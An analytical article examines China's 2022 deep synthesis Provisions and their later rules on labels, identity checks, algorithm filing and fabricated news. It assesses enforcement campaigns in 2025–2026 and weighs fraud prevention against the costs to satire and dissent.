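By 2026 the police were publishing such cases in batches. Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026) lists ten from that year, which the Ministry of Public Security released on 24 November. In the first, a man surnamed Ma used AI to make a video of people fleeing as the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon collapsed. His caption, as translated in Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026), told people that they were safer at home. Police took criminal coercive measures against Ma and two other men, one who had invented a flood at a night market in Guangzhou and one who had posed as a police officer. They imposed administrative penalties in the other seven cases.

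As the legal basis, the ministry cited Article 29 of the public security law, which allows up to ten days' detention for spreading rumours or false disaster reports to disturb public order. It also cited the criminal offence of inventing dangers, epidemics, disasters or police alerts, which carries up to seven years in prison if the consequences are serious. It did not mention the Provisions. Police can thus punish fabricated news without relying on Article 6.

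### Who decides what is fake?

One objection to Article 6 is that it protects official news from competition and lets officials decide what is fake. Hung Chin-fu (2023), a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, argues that the party would lose control of information outside the Central Propaganda Department's guidance if it left deep synthesis unchecked. He is interpreting the party's motives and cites no document from the department. He also thinks government bodies are exempt from the ban, though Article 6 contains no such exemption.

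Police action against ordinary rumours shows why the power to define falsehood matters. After a mudslide hit Gyirong Port in Tibet in August 2026, police penalised people for posting that 3,000 had died or gone missing. One of them had written that the news reported 1,400 dead. Global Times' *China’s cybersecurity police crack down on 10 online rumor cases* (2026) says the user had speculated without evidence, which may well be true. But when only licensed outlets may report on a disaster, few people can check an official death toll.

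Some fabrications are close to harmless. Newswav's *Two men detained in China* reports that two men were detained over a story that male giant pandas had mated, which spread with an apparently AI-made image.

The argument for the ban is that fabricated disaster reports do real harm. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a boy buried in rubble spread widely. The Asia Business Daily's *Child Trapped Under Building Debris 'So Pitiful'* quotes people asking whether the child was safe. Some accounts used such images to solicit donations, and the misinformation complicated relief work, according to the OECD's *AI-generated images fuel earthquake misinformation* (2025). In August 2026 the police published the case of a Shenzhen man who had used AI to alter official typhoon safety notices. Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related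 rumors* (2026) reports that his posts affected relief operations.

Most of this evidence comes from the police and state media, and the OECD entry is an AI-written summary of news reports. None of it measures the harm, for instance by showing that rescuers went to the wrong place. Still, the claim that a forged safety notice is dangerous during a typhoon needs little evidence.

Such forgeries do enough harm to justify banning them, but that harm doesn't justify the reposting rule, which also blocks true reports from unlisted outlets. A defender could argue that websites need a quick way to avoid fakes now that video is such weak evidence, and that a list of trusted outlets provides one. This argument is less convincing because the CAC openly requires political loyalty as well as accuracy, and has dropped two of the country's most respected news magazines from the list.

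## How do labels, identity checks and content reviews work, and what have they achieved?

The Provisions leave most of the control of synthetic media to the companies that offer the tools. The conspicuous label informs viewers, and the consent rule protects people whose faces or voices appear. Most of the companies' other duties help the authorities trace or stop content. The CAC has removed millions of items since 2025, but its figures do not measure how much synthetic content carries a label.

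### One face-swapped video

Suppose a woman uses a face-swapping app to make an advertisement in which a famous actor seems to recommend a health tonic. She wants to post it on a video platform.

The app's operator, as the provider, must first check who she is. Under Article 9 in the Cyberspace Administration of China's official text, it can use a mobile number, an identity-card number, an organisation's registration code or the state's online identity service. The operator may not let her publish anything until she passes this real-name verification. Viewers learn nothing from the check because her name does not appear on the video. But the police can use it to find her, which may also help the actor if he complains.

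Under Article 10 the operator must then review the material she puts in and the finished clip, using software or staff. It must also keep a database of features that help it recognise "illegal and harmful" information (违法和不良信息). "Harmful" is wider than "illegal", and the Provisions define neither. If the operator finds such information, it must deal with it, keep a record and report it to the CAC and other authorities. It can warn the user, restrict her account or close it. This review can stop a known scam, a pornographic fake or political speech before anyone sees it.

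The actor's main protection is Article 14, which requires the app to remind the woman to inform him and get his separate consent. The operator does not have to contact him or check that she has done so. An impostor can therefore ignore the reminder, though it may stop an honest user.

Article 15 applies before she opens the app. It requires companies that supply tools for generating or editing faces and voices to assess the tools' security, either themselves or through a professional body. The assessment could protect the actor if it leads the company to make the tool harder to misuse. The article does not require the company to publish the result.

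When the app produces the clip, Article 16 requires the operator to embed a mark that does not interfere with the clip's use, and to store logs. The mark identifies the clip as synthetic, and the logs can connect it to the woman's account, so this step mostly helps trace the clip.

Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on face swaps, cloned voices, human-like text, realistic virtual scenes and other substantially altered content if the public might be confused or misled. A convincing advertisement with a real actor's face clearly needs one. The label also protects the actor, because viewers can see that he may never have used the product. Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical means to delete, alter or hide the marks required by Articles 16 and 17.

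If the video still gets through, the actor can complain through the channel that Article 12 requires. The woman can appeal under the same article if the operator blocks her clip, but her appeal goes to that same operator.

### The algorithm registry

Some services must also register their algorithms with the CAC. The CAC created the registry in its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. According to Sheehan, companies submit basic information about an algorithm and assess its security themselves. Article 19 of the Provisions extends the registry to deep synthesis providers whose services have "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization". These providers must display their filing number where users can see it.

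Technical supporters must file "with reference to" the same requirement. It is unclear whether all of them must file or only those whose services meet the public opinion test. An overview by the law firm Han Kun, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), applies the test to both service providers and technical supporters.

Article 20 also requires a security assessment for any new product, application or function that meets the test. The test depends on a service's possible influence, so a company cannot avoid the assessment by showing that its users make only truthful or clearly labelled videos.

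Through these steps, the authorities learn which systems exist and who runs them. Under Article 21, they can also inspect a company and require it to provide technical and data support. If they find a serious security risk, they can make the company suspend updates or new user registrations. The public gets a filing number, which is not evidence that a particular video is genuine or harmless.

The latest published totals come from a related filing system for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) set up under its 2023 measures. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use models already on file, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The growth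 shows that more companies are filing, but the totals don't measure how well those companies label content or count deep synthesis algorithms.

### What changed after the draft

The CAC changed several of these duties between January and November 2022. The draft is in DigiChina's translation.

| Subject | January 2022 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Required, but no means named | Four accepted means named |
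| Illegal and harmful content | Provider must act on it | Provider must also keep records and report it |
| Conspicuous labels | On all listed kinds of content | On those kinds only if the public might be confused or misled |
| Unlabelled content | Provider must stop spreading it until it has a label | No such duty |
| Removal of marks | No ban | Ban for everyone |
| Filing | All providers, within ten working days | Providers that meet the public opinion test, and technical supporters |
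| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some breaches | None of its own; other laws apply |

Viewers lost some protection because a company can now leave a face swap without a visible label if it decides the clip is too obviously artificial to confuse anyone. That is sensible for a joke between friends, but the company decides before it knows where the clip will end up. The duty to halt unlabelled content is also gone, so the consequences of a missed label are less immediate.

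The CAC added a reporting duty and a ban on removing marks, but it dropped a requirement that providers be able to identify and trace content made with their services.

Dropping the fines did not necessarily make the rules more lenient. The draft reserved fines for companies that refused to correct a breach or committed a serious one, and only where no higher law already set a penalty. In 2022, the Cybersecurity Law allowed fines of up to 500,000 yuan for failing to verify users' identities, five times the draft's maximum. But the change made it harder for a company to tell how much it would be fined for a missing label.

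### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared within days of the signing. The Provisions formally covered chatbots like it, but many of their duties are better suited to people editing clips than to chatbots composing their own answers. A reviewer can block one bad answer, but the model may produce it again for the next user. The Provisions also deal only briefly with training data.

In 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. The measures hold a provider responsible as the producer of the content its model generates. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, and if a model produces illegal content, they must correct the model as well as remove the output. These additions suggest where officials found the Provisions insufficient. The measures kept the public opinion test for filing and security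 assessments, and they require companies to follow the Provisions on labels.

Companies still had to work out what a proper label looked like. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, specify this for each medium. For instance, a video needs a label on its opening screen and around the player, and audio needs a spoken or rhythmic signal. The embedded mark goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, and must include the provider's name or code and a content number. The user's name is not in the file, but investigators could presumably use the number to find the provider's logs and, through them, a verified account.

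The largest change affects platforms where people post synthetic content. If the woman uploads her tonic advertisement with its metadata intact, the video platform must label it as synthetic. If the metadata is missing but she declares that she used AI, the platform must warn that the clip may be synthetic. If she declares nothing but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must mark the clip as suspected synthetic. The 2022 draft would have required her app's operator to stop spreading an unlabelled clip, whereas the 2025 measures require the platform to add a warning.

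A user who accepts responsibility for labelling a file can also ask the provider for a copy without a visible label, which seems to defeat the purpose of the measures. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the embedded mark should remain. Viewers may therefore lose the warning while the authorities can still trace the file.

The ban on removing marks now also covers people who supply tools for removing them, but it applies only to "malicious" removal. The measures again set no penalties of their own.

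### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC began a campaign against AI misuse in April 2025 and by June had dealt with more than 3,500 products, some for cloning faces and voices or failing to label content (CGTN, *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* gives the number of items and accounts. TechNode (2026) reports the results of a separate action against unlabelled content in February 2026, and Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) covers both phases of the campaign that began that April.

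| Action | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, websites or apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | Over 3,500 |
| February 2026, unlabelled content | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given |
| 2026 campaign, first phase | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 |
| 2026 campaign, second phase, to 2 September | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 |

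The increase is large but hard to interpret. There may have been more synthetic content in 2026, or the authorities may have looked harder or counted more kinds of material. The second phase also covered violent and vulgar content and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Even in February, when the announced target was missing labels, the offences included invented stories and the impersonation of public figures.

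Local effort seems to matter a great deal. By mid-June 2025, Shanghai's regulator had overseen the removal of more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode (2025). If Shanghai counted the same way as the national regulator, it accounted for most of the national total.

Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called the February action the first major one disclosed since labels became mandatory. In April the CAC acted against the companies that make the tools, after finding that the video editor Jianying, the Maoxiang app and the image generator Jimeng had not labelled content properly. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 measures and the 2025 measures among the rules they broke, but not the Provisions. China Daily (2026) reported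 that the penalties included warnings and orders to correct the problem, and that the authorities also punished the individuals responsible. Neither account mentions a fine.

These reports credit the CAC and its local offices, and none of them describes a role for the Central Propaganda Department.

### Have the labels worked?

None of the enforcement figures measures compliance. Measuring it would require sampling synthetic videos and counting how many still had their labels after people had copied and reposted them. The number of removals also doesn't show whether viewers notice the labels or believe a labelled video less.

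International comparisons do not fill the gap. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examined 409 laws and policies on false information and found that enforcement can differ substantially from the written law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) includes China but assesses only written policy.

Individual cases show both successes and failures. In 2025 the video platform Douyin banned more than 1,000 accounts that used AI to impersonate the businessman Yu Donglai. The OECD's AI-written summary *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025) reports that authorities in the city of Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan. Douyin has also built a database of well-known people's faces to detect impostors. But People's Daily Online (2025) described an unnamed athlete whose AI double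 advertised eggs, and a linked product page showed more than 47,000 sales. A news platform's head of content safety told the paper that synthetic images and videos could go unflagged for hours.

Labels can also give people a new reason to doubt genuine footage. In August 2026 police publicised the case of a man in Yangzhou who had falsely claimed that a company's real video of a drifting car was AI-made, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

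Chinese specialists still think the risks are growing. In *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, which a Xinhua think tank published in September, Xin and Wang (2026) of Fudan University write that the visible flaws older detection tools relied on are disappearing fast. Fakes that include genuine footage are especially hard to catch, and platforms also struggle with clips that people have edited and moved elsewhere. Xin and Wang still want labels at the point of creation, along with checks wherever content spreads, which is roughly what the 2025 measures require.

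Li Siyu (2026), in *生成式人工智能可能引发的舆论风险及防范对策*, focuses more on politics. Li, of the party school in Liaoning province, warns that AI can manipulate public opinion and help hostile foreign forces spread deepfakes. Li's proposed remedies include more traceable labels and stricter use of the algorithm registry. Neither article estimates how many deepfakes are circulating, so both offer informed opinion rather than a measurement of the trend.

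### Fraud, satire and dissent

Critics expected the rule to suppress political speech. In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, Hine and Floridi (2022) argued that the draft gave platforms more responsibility for preserving social stability, which could restrict online freedoms. They saw the draft as evidence that the party was prepared to protect itself against threats from new technology. When the final rule took effect, Tech Monitor warned that sophisticated images of Winnie-the-Pooh, which people use to mock Xi Jinping, could now lead to prison.

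The Provisions can discourage satirists, although imprisoning one would require another law. Someone who wants to use an app to put Xi's face on a cartoon bear must provide a traceable identity and submit the image to a company that has to report "harmful" content. The app must also remind the user to ask Xi for consent. The Provisions contain no exception for parody, even if it is clearly labeled.

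It is hard to know how many people this deters, because there is no record of the jokes they decide not to make. There is better evidence that enforcement reaches beyond deception. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the 2026 campaign also targeted AI versions that "distort" classic literature and low-grade material that officials call "digital swill". An AI version of a classic novel can be in bad taste without being used for fraud or identity theft.

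The case for the rule is that deepfakes also hurt ordinary people, and that few governments had a working response in January 2023. In *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?*, Mollman (2023) presented China's rule as a case study for other countries facing the same problem. Someone whose voice has been cloned has good reason to want a label, a consent requirement and a way to find the person responsible.

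Identity checks are probably less effective against organised criminals than against ordinary users. Xin and Wang report that suspects change servers often and hide behind anonymous identities, and that people can run models on their own computers. A fraud gang can avoid an app's checks by running its own model, while an amateur satirist will probably use a popular app and a personal phone number. The checks may still catch careless impostors and people who post fakes for clicks.

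Preventing fraud is a strong reason to require consent and labels, and a reasonable one to keep logs that help investigators find a fraudster. It does not explain why companies should have to report content that is merely "harmful", or why the Provisions make no exception for labelled satire.

Sheehan says one aim of the rule is to protect citizens' data and privacy "from those using or developing AI". Citizens get no comparable protection against the party-state. Companies must report users' harmful content to the authorities and give inspectors the data they need, and the Provisions don't require a court order or require companies to inform users.
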